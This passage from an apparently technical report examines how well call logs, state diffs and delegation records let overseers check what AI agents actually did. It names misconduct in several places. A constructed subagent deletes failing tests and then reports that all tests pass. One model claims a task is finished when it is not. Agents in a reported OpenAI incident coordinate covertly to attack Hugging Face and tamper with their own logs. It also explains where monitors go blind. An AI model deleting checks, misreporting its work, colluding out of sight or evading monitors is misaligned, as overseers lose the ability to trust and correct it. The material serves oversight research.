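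Work that stays in a process's own memory leaves even less evidence. A program can discard half the entries in a list and average the rest without making a system call. If it then saves the average, a kernel monitor can record the write, but not that the program left out half the data.

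## Several actions inside one block of code

Some agents do almost all their work by writing blocks of code instead of issuing one structured call per action. The harness passes each block to an interpreter and returns what the code prints to the model. The call log has one entry per block, however many actions the code performs. For example, a block with two lines of Python can drop half the entries in a list and average the rest, and the log records both actions as one call.

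CodeAct (2024) established this format for general-purpose agents by having them act through executable Python instead of JSON, the structured text format of ordinary tool calls. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) restricted Claude Code and Codex to a single tool that runs Python and Bash and keeps its variables between calls. The share of tasks solved changed by less than three percentage points. Compared with the cheapest alternative set of tools, costs fell by 24.6% for Claude Code on computation tasks and by 19.9% for Codex on bug fixes, but did not change significantly for Claude Code on bug fixes or Codex on computation tasks. An agent restricted in this way has to make every file edit in a script, so its log has no file-tool entries naming the files it changed.

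Code can also call tools. Anthropic and Cloudflare have both described setups in which the model writes a program that uses outside services through Model Context Protocol tools. Yang, Yu and Desell cite industry reports that this reduces token use by about 98–99%. Intermediate results can stay inside the program without entering the model's input, in which case a log of what the harness returned to the model will also lack them.

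### Which operations the harness can log

A harness can log an inner tool call separately if the call has to leave the interpreter and pass through the harness. Other operations in the same block do not take that route. The following lines come from a constructed program that works on customer records:

| Operation in the code | What carries it out | Possible source of a separate record |
|---|---|---|
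| `crm.update(42, "closed")`, a tool that the harness provides | The harness, then the customer database | The harness |
| `os.remove("old.csv")` | The operating system | A kernel monitor or a file diff |
| `requests.post(url, data=report)` | The operating system, then a remote server | A network proxy or the server's own log |
| `rows = rows[::2]`, which drops every second record | The interpreter, in its own memory | Only the code and whatever it prints |

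Even for the first operation, the harness's developers decide whether to record inner calls and whether to note which block made each one. The agent may also be able to bypass the tool. If its code can reach the customer database over the network with valid credentials, it can send the update itself, and the update would then be missing from even a complete list of inner tool calls.

### Actions per block in a robot study

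Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, counted the actions in such blocks. They had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, control simulated robots on 700 task instances, such as putting a bowl on a plate or closing an oven door. The model attempted each twice, once with ordinary tool calls and once by writing Python.

Both versions used the same primitives, ready-made functions for single robot operations. Some move an arm or close the gripper, others locate an object in a camera image, and a few hand control to a separately trained model that can grasp things. Each primitive was a tool in the tool-calling version and a method of a Python object called `robo` in the code version, where the model wrote one block of code, or cell, per turn. The limit was 40 model calls per task, or 100 for the longer kitchen tasks.

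The researchers then counted acting primitives, meaning those that move the robot or its gripper:

| | Code | Ordinary tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Acting primitives per cell or model call, on average | 2.1 | 0.65 |
| Cells or model calls with two or more | 45% | 0.2% |

The figure of 0.65 is below one because many tool calls only looked at the scene or located an object. The second row matters more for call-level alignment. Matching one plan step to one call would have hidden a second movement in nearly half the code cells, but rarely with ordinary tool calling, where only 45 of 18,585 model calls combined two acting tools.

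Those cells also contained more actions than the average suggests. If 55% of cells ran at most one acting primitive and the overall average was 2.1, the remaining 45% must have averaged at least 3.4. On RoboTwin 2.0, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, only 24% of cells ran two or more, but by the same arithmetic those cells averaged more than four.

The count still understates the movements, because a single call to the grasping model counts as one primitive even though it moves the arm through a series of positions. But in 35% of all cells, the agent took one step and then looked at the result, much as it would with a tool call. The figures come from one model in simulation, and a coding agent's scripts might contain more or fewer actions.

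Developers still have good reasons to choose the code version. It solved 71.7% of the instances, compared with 63.1% for tool calling. On instances both versions solved, it used 49% fewer model calls and 65% fewer input tokens.

### Why the text does not fix the number of actions

In one of the recorded episodes, the robot has picked up a bowl and has to carry it to a plate. This is a simplified version of the loop the model wrote:

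```
for point in [halfway, above_plate]:
    result = robo.move_to(point)
    print(result)
    if not result.reached:
        break
robo.show("agentview")
```

The code contains `move_to` once, inside a loop that moves the arm once if it fails to reach the halfway point and twice if it gets there. Si and colleagues list five primitive calls for the full cell. Three of them located the bowl, read the robot's position and took a picture, so the loop must have moved the arm twice. A reader of the call log could also have worked this out, but only because the model's code happened to print the result of each move.

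In another cell, the model defined a function that lowers an arm in steps of 8 millimetres and stops if a step falls short or if the arm stops descending or drifts sideways. From 10 centimetres above the target, the function could make between one and thirteen moves. The model then reused it in the next cell, where the text contains only the function's name. Across the study, 7% of cells called a function from an earlier cell. A program that parses code to assign plan phases would have to keep track of these earlier definitions, and it still couldn't determine how many times each loop ran.

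The text can also overstate what happened. If a line causes an error that the code does not handle, the cell stops there, but the log still contains the lines that never ran. The runtime also ends a cell before its next movement if the task has already succeeded. Timeouts cause a different problem because Codex, which served as the harness, reported a timeout after 300 seconds without cancelling the cell. The robot could therefore keep moving after the log had recorded the end of the call.

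Counting calls to `robo` as they occur avoids these problems, because every movement in this setup has to go through that object. But it doesn't cover everything the code did. In 30% of cells, the model did calculations with NumPy, a numerical library, for example to work out a block's position and orientation from camera data. A plan step such as "locate the block" might therefore match nothing in the list of primitives.

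### Comparing a service's data before and after

An observer can also ignore the calls and examine what changed. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for agents that write code to use four workplace services: Slack (messaging), Box (file storage), Linear (project management) and Google Calendar. The agent writes Bash commands that send requests to a service's API, its interface for other programs. A sandbox redirects these requests to a replica of the service. The replica keeps its data in a database with a table for each kind of item, such as messages or files.

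The benchmark copies the tables before and after the run. Let T_before and T_after be the rows of one table at those two moments, and let x.pk be a row's primary key, the identifier it keeps when its other fields change. The added, deleted and modified rows are:

Δ_add = T_after \ T_before

Δ_del = T_before \ T_after

Δ_mod = { (x, x′) : x.pk = x′.pk and x ≠ x′ }

The sign \ means "rows in the first set that are not in the second", x is a row from before the run, and x′ is a row from after it. As written, the first two formulas also include the new and old versions of every modified row. A program that uses them must remove those pairs, or compare keys instead of whole rows, to avoid counting one edit as three changes.

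Each task comes with assertions about the diff, for instance that the agent deleted exactly one file with a certain name. A task can also list fields to ignore, such as the time of the last update, which differs from run to run. The benchmark then applies a closed-world rule: every change must either match an assertion or affect only ignored fields. Let clean be 1 if the run obeys this rule and 0 if it does not. Then:

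Pass = clean × [every assertion holds]

Score = clean × (number of assertions that hold)

The square bracket is 1 if the condition is true and 0 otherwise. To combine tasks, the researchers add the scores and divide by the total number of assertions.

An unexpected change therefore reduces a run's score to zero, even if the agent did everything the user wanted. This is much stricter than call-based plan measures, which ignore extra actions or deduct only part of the score for them. The closed-world rule also requires the task's author to foresee every legitimate change. Pysklo and colleagues can do that because each of their tasks has a known starting state and a narrow request. In ordinary work, an agent may have a good reason to create a file or folder that nobody listed in advance.

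### One task and its expected diff

In one of the Box tasks, the user asks the agent to find the plain-text files about Argentina's 2001 economic crisis. There are two copies, one in the history folder and one misfiled in the root folder. The agent should delete the misfiled copy, read the other, and tag it "Latin_America" if it mentions Argentina. The shortest solution takes four API requests.

This expected diff is a reconstruction from the request, with simplified names:

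| Change | Table | Row | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | Files | The copy in the root folder | 1 |
| Modified | Files | The copy in the history folder, which gains the tag | 1 |

An agent that makes both changes passes, whether it sends four separate commands or writes one script with a loop. If it only deletes the misfiled copy, one of the two assertions holds, so it earns half the points but does not pass. If it makes both changes and also renames the history folder, it earns nothing.

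### Results on 224 tasks

Pysklo and colleagues tested nine models from 2025 on 224 such tasks. Without API documentation, DeepSeek-v3.2 did best, passing 76% of tasks and scoring 88.1 out of 100. Llama 4 Scout did worst, passing 29% and scoring 38.0. These models are too old to show what agents can do in late 2026. The headline results also do not separate runs that missed a required change from runs that made an extra one, the distinction that matters most for plan fidelity.

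Documentation for the relevant service raised the pass rate by 7.0 percentage points on average. The gain in score was largest on tasks involving Box Hubs, a feature released too recently to appear in most of the models' training data. When Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had to organise files into a hub without the documentation, it tried an older feature, received empty responses and then reported that it had finished. The data contained no finished hub, although the list of requests might have looked like a reasonable attempt.

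### Real and simulated changes to applications

Some benchmarks let agents describe a change instead of making it, for example by writing a calendar entry to a text file. *STAGE-Claw* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with changes to real applications. In its 40 tasks, an agent works with files, email, a calendar, reminders and notes on a computer, and a program checks the final state. The researchers then rewrote the tasks so the agent only had to write text simulating the expected changes.

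| Average score | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.5-Plus |
|---|---|---|
| With real changes | 59.78 | 59.74 |
| With simulated changes | 66.71 | 64.57 |
| Gap | 6.93 | 4.83 |

Liang and colleagues conclude that checking only text overestimates what agents accomplish. That is plausible, but their breakdown of the gap weakens the evidence. Across the 80 pairs of runs (two models on 40 tasks), they attribute 7 differences to failed executions. These average 76.57 points and would raise the overall average by 6.7 points, more than the whole gap of 5.9. Another 13 differences, which they attribute to mismatches between real and simulated state, add about 2.3 points. The remaining pairs partly offset both. Because the main comparison uses one run per model, a few unlucky executions could account for much of the result.

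The failure analysis gives stronger support for checking the actual state of applications. In 95.4% of the runs that did not pass, at least one change to an application such as the calendar or notes was missing, incomplete or misdirected. Agents often wrote plausible intermediate files without updating the application. Call names would have done little to reveal these failures, because 79.8% of all tool calls went to the shell and related tools.

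A state snapshot can only show changes to the fields it records. The snapshot methods listed by Liang and colleagues record the contents of files, but only the titles of notes, the names of reminders, and the next 30 days of the calendar. If an agent deleted the text of a note but kept its title, or changed an appointment two months away, the snapshots would still match, and the change would be missed unless the task's own checking program looked further.

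### What the end state leaves out

Even a snapshot with every field describes a single moment. In the Argentina task, an agent could act in any of these ways and produce the same two changes:

| What the agent did | Departure from the request |
|---|---|
| Deleted the misfiled copy, read the other and tagged it | None |
| Deleted the misfiled copy and tagged the other without reading it | Skipped the check |
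| Read and tagged the correct copy, then deleted the misfiled one | Changed the order |
| Followed the request, but made the history folder public for a minute | Exposed the files |

Reading or searching for a file changes no row. In Agent-Diff, 55% of tasks involve reading and 80% involve searching. The final state often provides indirect evidence of these steps. In about two-thirds of the tasks, the agent has to look up identifiers missing from the request, so a change to the right item suggests that it searched. But guessing is easy in the Argentina task, since a file about that country's crisis almost certainly mentions the country.

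A single diff also omits the order of changes, so it can't be used to calculate Liu and colleagues' order score. Real services often store when an item was created or last edited, and an observer who keeps those timestamps can recover part of the sequence. Agent-Diff lets task authors ignore the timestamps because otherwise every run would appear to contain unexpected changes.

Ignoring timestamps also removes a clue to changes that cancel out. When an agent makes a folder public and then private again, the folder's other fields return to their old values, and a new update time may be the only trace. In a physical example from the robot study, the robot had to put a moka pot on a stove. It dropped the pot, turned it upright and set it on the burner, and the benchmark counted the task as solved. The fall does no harm in simulation, but a plan for a real kitchen would presumably rule it out.

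Some effects are not recorded in the tables. Pysklo and colleagues leave out notifications, which they say the agent cannot observe and are irrelevant to the evaluation. That is reasonable for testing whether an agent can use an API, but a notification may be the effect that matters most to someone overseeing an agent. If an agent invites 200 people to the wrong meeting and then deletes the event, the calendar looks as it did before, but the invitations may already be in people's inboxes.

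A diff also doesn't show which route the agent took to a change. Pysklo and colleagues consider this an advantage, because an agent may find another valid solution. But to learn how runs had gone wrong, they returned to the traces and had Google's Gemini 3 Flash label 4,032 of them. The categories included doing things in the wrong order and claiming actions that the trace did not contain.

Taking a snapshot after every block of code would trace each change to one block, but not to a line within it. If a block made a change and then reversed it, the snapshots before and after would still match. Agent-Diff's sandbox could supply much of the missing detail, because it already intercepts every request that the agent's code sends to a service. An ordered list of those requests would include the reads, the reversed changes and each pass through a loop, but not anything the code did between requests.

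## Work handed to subagents

An agent can also hand part of its task to a subagent. The parent agent sends an instruction and later receives a summary. The subagent may make dozens of tool calls to do the work, but the parent's call log has a single entry for all of it.

In this constructed example, the parent's plan has the step "fix the failing login test":

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Parent's call log | Instruction: "Find out why the login test fails and fix it." Result, six minutes later: "The session timeout was too short. I corrected it, and all tests pass." |
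| Child's call log | Opened nine files, changed the timeout, ran the tests, deleted two tests that still failed, ran the tests again |

Everything in the summary is true, since the tests that failed no longer exist, and the parent's log matches the plan.

The child's log shows the deletion, but an observer has to find that log and know which of the parent's calls it belongs to. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this link is missing. Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses a third-party skill to call an outside service. The log records B's call to the service but not that A initiated the task.

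### The execution graph and the authority graph

Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, ask which actions in a company's logs belong to the same delegation. They define a delegation as a lasting grant of authority from a user or service to an agent, and they describe delegated work with two graphs.

The execution graph shows which events caused which others. It consists of the recorded events E and the causal links between them:

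G_exec = (E, R_causal)

The authority graph shows where each delegation came from. It consists of the delegations D and the links between them, with a link from d to d′ if an agent working under d created d′, for instance by starting a subagent:

G_auth = (D, R_lineage)

A further relation, R_auth, assigns each event to the delegation under which it took place. The events to compare with a plan are then those under the plan's delegation d and all its descendants:

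E*(d) = { e : (d′, e) ∈ R_auth, where d′ = d or d′ descends from d }

Ordinary logs contain the events and some of the causal links, but not R_auth. The causal links cannot replace it because they don't show which events belong to the same delegation. Two searches that an agent runs in parallel belong to one delegation, although neither caused the other. A single causal chain can also cross from one delegation into another when a parent starts a subagent with narrower permissions.

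### Six events and two delegations

Mishra and Sharad illustrate the problem with an agent that works on two delegations, d₁ and d₂, at overlapping times. A trace here is a set of events that share an identifier. Tracing software passes this identifier from one request to the requests it triggers.

| Event | Tool and action | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Drive: read a file | A |
| e₂ | Slack: read messages | B |
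| e₃ | Drive: read another file | A |
| e₄ | Confluence: read a page | B |
| e₅ | Slack: post a message | B |
| e₆ | Drive: write a file | A |

They suggest picking out the events of d₁ by taking either everything in trace A or everything that used Drive. Both methods give the same answer, because trace A contains exactly the three Drive events. The example therefore fails to show the intended ambiguity, in which both methods fit the same log but give different answers.

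Other assignments do show it. For example, the table is consistent with d₁ being a request to post a summary of a Drive file in Slack (e₁, e₂, e₅) and d₂ being a request to update a Drive document from a Confluence page (e₃, e₄, e₆).

The general proof, which doesn't depend on the example, assumes that no recorded detail reveals the delegation, so one can reassign events from d₁ to d₂ without changing the log. The proof is valid, but its conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. Real logs often contain hints, such as a file name that appears in both the instruction and a later call. The proof shows that a log may leave the question open, but it doesn't show that investigators usually fail to answer it.

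### Why session and trace identifiers fail

A simple remedy would be to attach a session or task identifier to every event. Mishra and Sharad give three reasons why this is not enough:

- Retries: an agent that fails and starts again may open a new session. One delegation then has several identifiers, and a search for one of them misses the rest.
- Fragmented runtimes: a subagent may run in a different program or on another company's servers, which assign identifiers of their own.
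- Re-delegation: a flat identifier cannot express that one delegation came from another. If parent and child share an identifier, an observer cannot separate their work. If they have different ones, nothing connects them.

Trace identifiers fail for similar reasons. They follow causal links, so a retry, or a task that another program takes from a queue, may start a new trace.

Mishra and Sharad propose a gateway, a program that sits between agents and their tools. It issues an identifier for each delegation, records which earlier delegation led to it, and attaches both to every tool call. It marks calls that arrive without a delegation. The gateway has to issue the identifiers itself, because an agent that could choose its own could attribute its actions to someone else's delegation.

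In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet, searches the customer database, reads an employee pay table, and then posts a detailed breakdown to a Slack channel with many members. With a delegation identifier, all four actions appear under one request, and the last two stand out. The gateway does not determine whether the user wanted them, and it records tool calls rather than their effects.

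### A test on synthetic logs

Mishra and Sharad measured how badly existing methods do by generating logs for simulated workflows and trying to recover each delegation's events. They grouped events by trace identifier, by time window, or by a combination of identifiers, time, user, agent and tool. Recall is the share of a delegation's events that the method found. The table gives median recall, with the fifth percentile in brackets.

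| Workflow | Trace identifier | Time window | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads from several tools | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
| Several cooperating agents | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Repeated retries | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

Trace identifiers did very badly on the first and last workflows, where a typical delegation consisted of 35 and 55 causally separate pieces.

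The combined method's perfect recall does not show that its groupings are accurate, because a method that put every event into one group would also have a recall of 1. Precision, the share of the grouped events that belong to the delegation, would reveal such overgrouping, but it is not among the study's three reconstruction measures. Mishra and Sharad instead count how many groupings fit the log, with medians between 1,107 and 107,718 for the combined method. Their text and results table also attribute two of the figures to different methods. For example, the text attributes the 0.79 to the combined method, while the table lists it under the time window, as reported above.

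The workflow with cooperating agents most resembles work with subagents, but it is the weakest test of the argument. Each delegation produced one connected trace, so the fragmentation that should make subagents hard to follow did not occur. Mishra and Sharad acknowledge this and call the alignment a coincidence.

The gateway's own recall is 1 by construction because it records the answer, but only for calls that pass through it, which were about 80% of calls in the simulation. In a small working deployment, the gateway added 247 bytes per event and less than 0.3 milliseconds to 95% of calls. The main practical difficulty is therefore probably getting every agent to use the gateway, including agents that another company runs.

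### Attribution completeness and chain depth

Nian and colleagues define two measures of how well records connect actions to the people and agents behind them. Let S be the set of relevant actions. For each action s in S, ρ(s) is the true chain of responsibility, from the component that acted back to whoever began the work. ρ̂(s) is the longest unbroken part of that chain, starting from the component that acted, that an auditor can recover from the records. Vertical bars denote the number of items in a set or chain.

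Attribution completeness (AC) is the share of actions with a fully recovered chain:

AC = |{ s ∈ S : |ρ̂(s)| = |ρ(s)| }| / |S|

Attribution chain depth (ACD) is the average length of the recovered part:

ACD = (1 / |S|) × Σ |ρ̂(s)|

Suppose a run has four relevant actions. For simplicity, the chains in this example include only agents and the user, although Nian and colleagues also count tools and services.

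| Action | True chain | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The parent edits a configuration file | Parent, user | 2 of 2 |
| The child runs the tests | Child, parent, user | 3 of 3 |
| The child deletes a folder | Child, parent, user | 1 of 3 |
| The child's own subagent uploads a file | Subagent, child, parent, user | 2 of 4 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so AC is 0.5. ACD is (2 + 3 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 2, while the true chains have an average length of 3.

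If the parent had done everything itself and the records were complete, ACD would also be 2, but AC would be 1. Chain depth is therefore hard to interpret without the true depth. AC has a different weakness, because it gives a deleted folder the same weight as a test run, and one missing link the same weight as three. Both measures also require the true chain. Researchers know it when they have set up the delegation themselves, but after an incident investigators are usually still trying to find it out.

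Sometimes only the final text survives. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in each agent's output, so that an auditor with the right key can tell which agent wrote which passage. In groups of four to six agents, it attributed 81.8–86.7% of tokens (words or parts of words) correctly. Because the signals are only in the text, the method could identify the subagent that wrote a sentence in a summary but not the one that deleted a folder.

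### Grafting a child's trace into its parent's

If both logs survive, an observer can join them. *Causal-Temporal Event Graphs* (Foldvik, 2026) gives a formal model for this. Each agent's record is a tree in which every event except the first has exactly one parent. Each event also has a type and a timestamp, and the timestamp must be later than its parent's.

When a subagent finishes, its parent attaches the completed tree at the event that started it. Let G₁ be the parent's tree, p the event in it that started the child, G₂ the child's tree, and r₂ the child's first event. The joined tree G is:

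nodes(G) = nodes(G₁) ∪ nodes(G₂)

edges(G) = edges(G₁) ∪ edges(G₂) ∪ { (p, r₂) }

The graft keeps both records unchanged and adds one link between them. The result is a valid tree of the same kind exactly when p happened before r₂:

t₁(p) < t₂(r₂)

In the login example, p is the call with the instruction to fix the test, and r₂ is the child's first action. After the graft, an observer can follow the links from the deletion of the two tests back to p. But if the agents run on different machines whose clocks are out of sync, the child may appear to start before its parent called it, and the condition would fail for an ordinary delegation.

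The agents have to record these links while they work because, as Foldvik proves, the order of events alone does not determine what caused what. If two subagents work at the same time and the harness writes their actions to one log in time order, that order does not show which subagent deleted a file. The model also works when a subagent crashes, since the unfinished record is still a valid tree that the parent can attach.

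Allowing only one parent per event can leave causes out of the tree. A parent agent may edit a file because of something a subagent reported, but it cannot tell which event in the subagent's work led to the finding unless it examines the subagent's record, so the tree has no link from the finding to the edit. Foldvik's work is also purely mathematical, and it distinguishes a well-formed record from a correct one. A tree can meet every condition even if an agent has attached an event to the wrong cause.

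### One step or many

Foldvik mentions that an alternative to grafting is to keep the delegation as a single node in the parent's record and store the child's tree separately. Anyone who measures plan fidelity must make the same choice, and it can change the score.

Take the plan N R P V again (navigate, reproduce, patch, validate). The parent hands the reproduction step to a subagent and does the rest itself. The subagent searches the repository (N), runs the existing tests to see what already fails (T), writes and runs a reproduction test (R), and pushes that test to a remote server (X). Liu and colleagues' scores for the run depend on how it is read:

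| Treatment of the delegation | Sequence | PPF | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, labelled from the instruction | N, R, P, V | 1 | 1 |
| Expanded into the child's actions | N, N, T, R, X, P, V | 4/6 | 0.87 |

If the subagent's work is counted as one step, the push doesn't show. Expanding the step shows the push, but PPF again penalises running the existing tests as much as pushing. A plan for the whole task seldom lists every action a step will need, so a careful subagent can easily look unfaithful.

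It makes more sense to keep the delegation as one step in the parent's sequence and judge the child's actions separately. The judge would check whether the instruction matches the plan step, whether each action serves the instruction, and whether any action breaks a limit on the whole run, such as a ban on publishing code. In the example, running the existing tests would pass these checks and the push would not. The push is a departure for the person who approved the plan, whether or not the parent asked for it, but judging the child separately also helps to locate the fault. The parent's log would already show the departure if the parent had told the child to push the test, whereas only the child's record would show it if the child did so unasked.

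When work passes through several levels of delegation, the judge needs the original plan as well as each agent's own instruction. "Reproduce the bug" may become "get realistic test data", which may become "download the customer database". Each instruction is a plausible way to carry out the one before it, but the user who approved the first might well have refused the last.

When subagents work in parallel, the order score (POC) also depends on which one finishes first. Suppose the parent starts one subagent on the reproduction test and another on the patch. If the test is ready first, the merged sequence is N, R, P, V and POC is 1. If the patch is ready first, POC falls to 3/4, although the parent made the same decisions. It would be better to judge the parent's own order by when it issued the instructions, and to use the times of the actions to check whether the patch came after the test.

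Treating delegation as one step is reasonable when the subagent can only read files and return text, and the plan does not restrict what it may read. A subagent that can write files, run commands or send messages needs its own assessment. This assessment requires the subagent's full record, which may be hard to find if the parent agent started it from inside a block of code.

### Coordination without a parent

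Both the gateway and the graft rely on one agent openly starting another. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents coordinated without that link while taking a cybersecurity skills test in an environment meant to be isolated. They attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious internal activity on 19 July and connected it with the attack the next day.

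OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but they left messages for one another in a shared repository of software packages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI for the investigation.

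Agents delegated work to each other on the board anyway. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed parts of the work on. Of 30 randomly sampled agents, 9 had at some point received work directly or indirectly from this one. The harness had not started any agent on another's behalf, so these assignments would not appear in a log as subagent calls. An authority graph would probably have contained a separate delegation for each agent's test task, with no links between them. METR notes that agents may have taken the assignments as instructions, but no person had given the sender authority to issue them.

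#### Which records the investigators used

METR relied mainly on two sets of records:

| Record | Size | Contents | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the message board | About 1.2 million entries, forming over 70,000 messages and files | What agents posted for one another | Messages that agents exchanged elsewhere |
| Transcripts | About 1,300 | The actions and reasoning of one agent each | Small parts of most transcripts, and exact times for individual actions |

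The investigators reconstructed the coordination by tracing messages on the board to the agents that wrote and read them. To see how complete the transcripts were, they sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of it. They also had to estimate when each action took place, and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls.

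A single agent's transcript would have revealed the board, since agents often reacted with excitement when they found it. It would also have contained the messages that the agent read and wrote, and its reasons for joining in. But it would have included other agents' work only as they described it in their messages, and could not have shown how many agents were involved or who acted on a message. A list of the agent's calls without results or reasoning would have shown even less, because many were requests to a package repository that the agents had permission to use.

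The repository's own records might not have identified the agents either. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads accessed the repository with the same credential, so a log that identified users by credential would have listed those workloads as one user. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the main board appeared on 8 July.

On 27 June, OpenAI's staff followed up an alert and found that agents in an earlier run were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not see the significance of the agents' communication at the time.

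#### How far the records can be trusted

METR also found clear evidence that agents had tampered with the records of their own tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These cases were all small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler tampering. An observer who inserts a subagent's log into its parent's should therefore check at least the important actions against a record that neither agent can change.

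The investigation itself depended heavily on subagents. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed large trees of subagents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a lot of data for an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another summarised a plainly malicious and deceptive action without making its malice or deception clear. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. For these reasons, METR is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people could examine by hand.

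## Changes in the environment between calls

A command's effects depend on the state of the environment, so the same command can have different effects at different times, even when one agent does all the work and its call log is complete. An earlier action by the agent may have changed what a later call does (a deferred effect), or another person or program may change something while the agent works (an outside change).

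Neither a deferred effect nor an outside change alters the text of the later call. For a deferred effect, suppose an agent follows a project's setup instructions and tells Git to use the hooks in the project's folder, which are scripts that run automatically at certain moments, such as before each commit. Twenty calls later, the agent runs `git commit` as planned, and a hook reformats six files before the commit. For an outside change, suppose the agent checks that a settings file points to the test database. A colleague then switches the file to the production database, and the agent runs `./reset-db.sh` as planned.

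### Deferred effects

Git saves the hook setting on disk, so, as *MOSAIC* (2026) points out, it still applies however many steps later, even when the agent runs each command in a fresh shell. Changes to a shell's start-up file can also carry over to later commands. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), one experimental payload redefines `git` in that file so that later commits also add a comment to Python files.

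Changes to the search path, the list of folders in which a shell looks for programs, can also alter what a later command does. If an agent installs a second version of Python in a folder near the top of the list, `python test.py` may start a different interpreter from then on. An agent may also leave a process running, such as a watcher that rebuilds an application whenever a file changes. A later one-line edit then replaces the whole build output too.

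Harnesses have hooks of their own. Developers use them, for example, to format code after each edit (*YUL*, 2026). The user chose this formatting, so it would be unfair to count it as the agent's departure from the plan. Attackers can also add hooks. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an attack in May 2026 compromised about 323 packages for the JavaScript package manager npm. The attack's code added a hook to Claude Code's settings that ran at the start of later sessions. The harness starts such a hook itself, so the hook would not appear among the model's tool calls.

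Scoring a deferred effect requires knowing who set it up. In the Git example, a state diff after the setup call would show a changed setting, and one after the commit would show six reformatted files, but neither would show that the setting caused the reformatting. If the plan did not provide for the hook, the agent departed from the plan at the setup call, and attributing the departure to the commit would place it twenty calls too late. AgentLoupe's labels, which pass from a file to any process that opens it, could link the setting to the reformatting, but they would also mark every other Git command that reads the same settings file.

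### Other people and agents at work

Agents often share a project. *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites a count of 33,596 pull requests by coding agents, of which 79.4% were open at the same time as another agent's. Such overlaps occurred in 40.2% of the 2,807 repositories. Pull requests usually come from separate branches, so the count does not measure how often one agent changed files that another was using.

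The risk is more direct when two sessions work in the same folder. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that they can overwrite each other's edits or "validate against a moving target". For example, an agent's tests may pass only because another session has half-finished a change to the same module.

### A record that changes after the agent has read it

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) tested what agents do when a value changes after they have seen it. They built a simulated workplace with two main tasks.

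In the clinic task, the agent uses email, a calendar and a booking portal to find and confirm a suitable appointment. While it works, the location of a clinic session changes. In the insurance task, the agent approves a claim, and the reimbursement limit changes. The correct amount is:

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

In one case, the claim is for 4,206.18 and the deductible is 350, which leaves an eligible amount of 3,856.18. The limit falls from 6,725 to 1,700, so the agent should approve 1,700. If it relies on the old limit, it approves 3,856.18. In other cases the limit rises above the eligible amount, so an agent that copies the new limit also gets the answer wrong.

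The timing depends on what the agent has loaded:

1. The portal serves the page with the old value, which arms the trigger.
2. The agent's next request for the booking or approval form changes the record, once and without an announcement.
3. The agent reaches a review step and then confirms the booking or approval.

If the record had changed before step 1, the agent would never have received the old value, and a mistake would have had some other cause. In 46 insurance runs, the record changed 12 to 55 seconds after the agent last loaded the old limit and 22 to 200 seconds before the agent approved the claim.

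#### Certifying the change

Before any model ran, Kadu and colleagues used scripts to check that each task's change mechanism altered the intended record exactly once, at the right request, and altered no unrelated record. One script had to complete the task after the change, to show that it was still possible. Others deliberately acted incorrectly, for instance by using the old value, and had to fail. A task was not certified if any check was inconclusive. The researchers also made control versions in which an unrelated session or policy changed, so the mechanism ran but the right answer stayed the same.

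After each run, separate code used the saved logs to recheck whether the change had happened as intended. The scorer then checked the final records, including for changes that should not have happened. The same team wrote all of this code, so both checks could have missed a shared misunderstanding.

#### What the agents did

The researchers varied only the information the agent received at the review step. In the clinic task, it received nothing extra, a reminder with a link to the session record, or both plus the current location. In the insurance task, it received either nothing extra or the current policy record, which includes the limit but not the amount to approve. The agent could reopen the original page in every condition.

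| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

The clinic result is the strongest. Thirteen tasks succeeded with the location shown but not with the reminder, and none succeeded only with the reminder. This difference remained significant after correction for the paper's twelve planned tests (p = 0.003). Sonnet's improvement was significant before correction (p = 0.008) but not after (p = 0.078), and Gemini's was not significant (p = 0.063).

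Without the display, Opus looked up the insurance policy again after the change in all ten runs, while Sonnet did so in one. In the clinic task, Opus followed the reminder's link in only 1 of 16 runs. Wording may explain part of the difference between the two tasks, since the insurance instructions call for the limit "as it stands when you approve" and the clinic instructions contain nothing similar.

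#### What the study does not estimate

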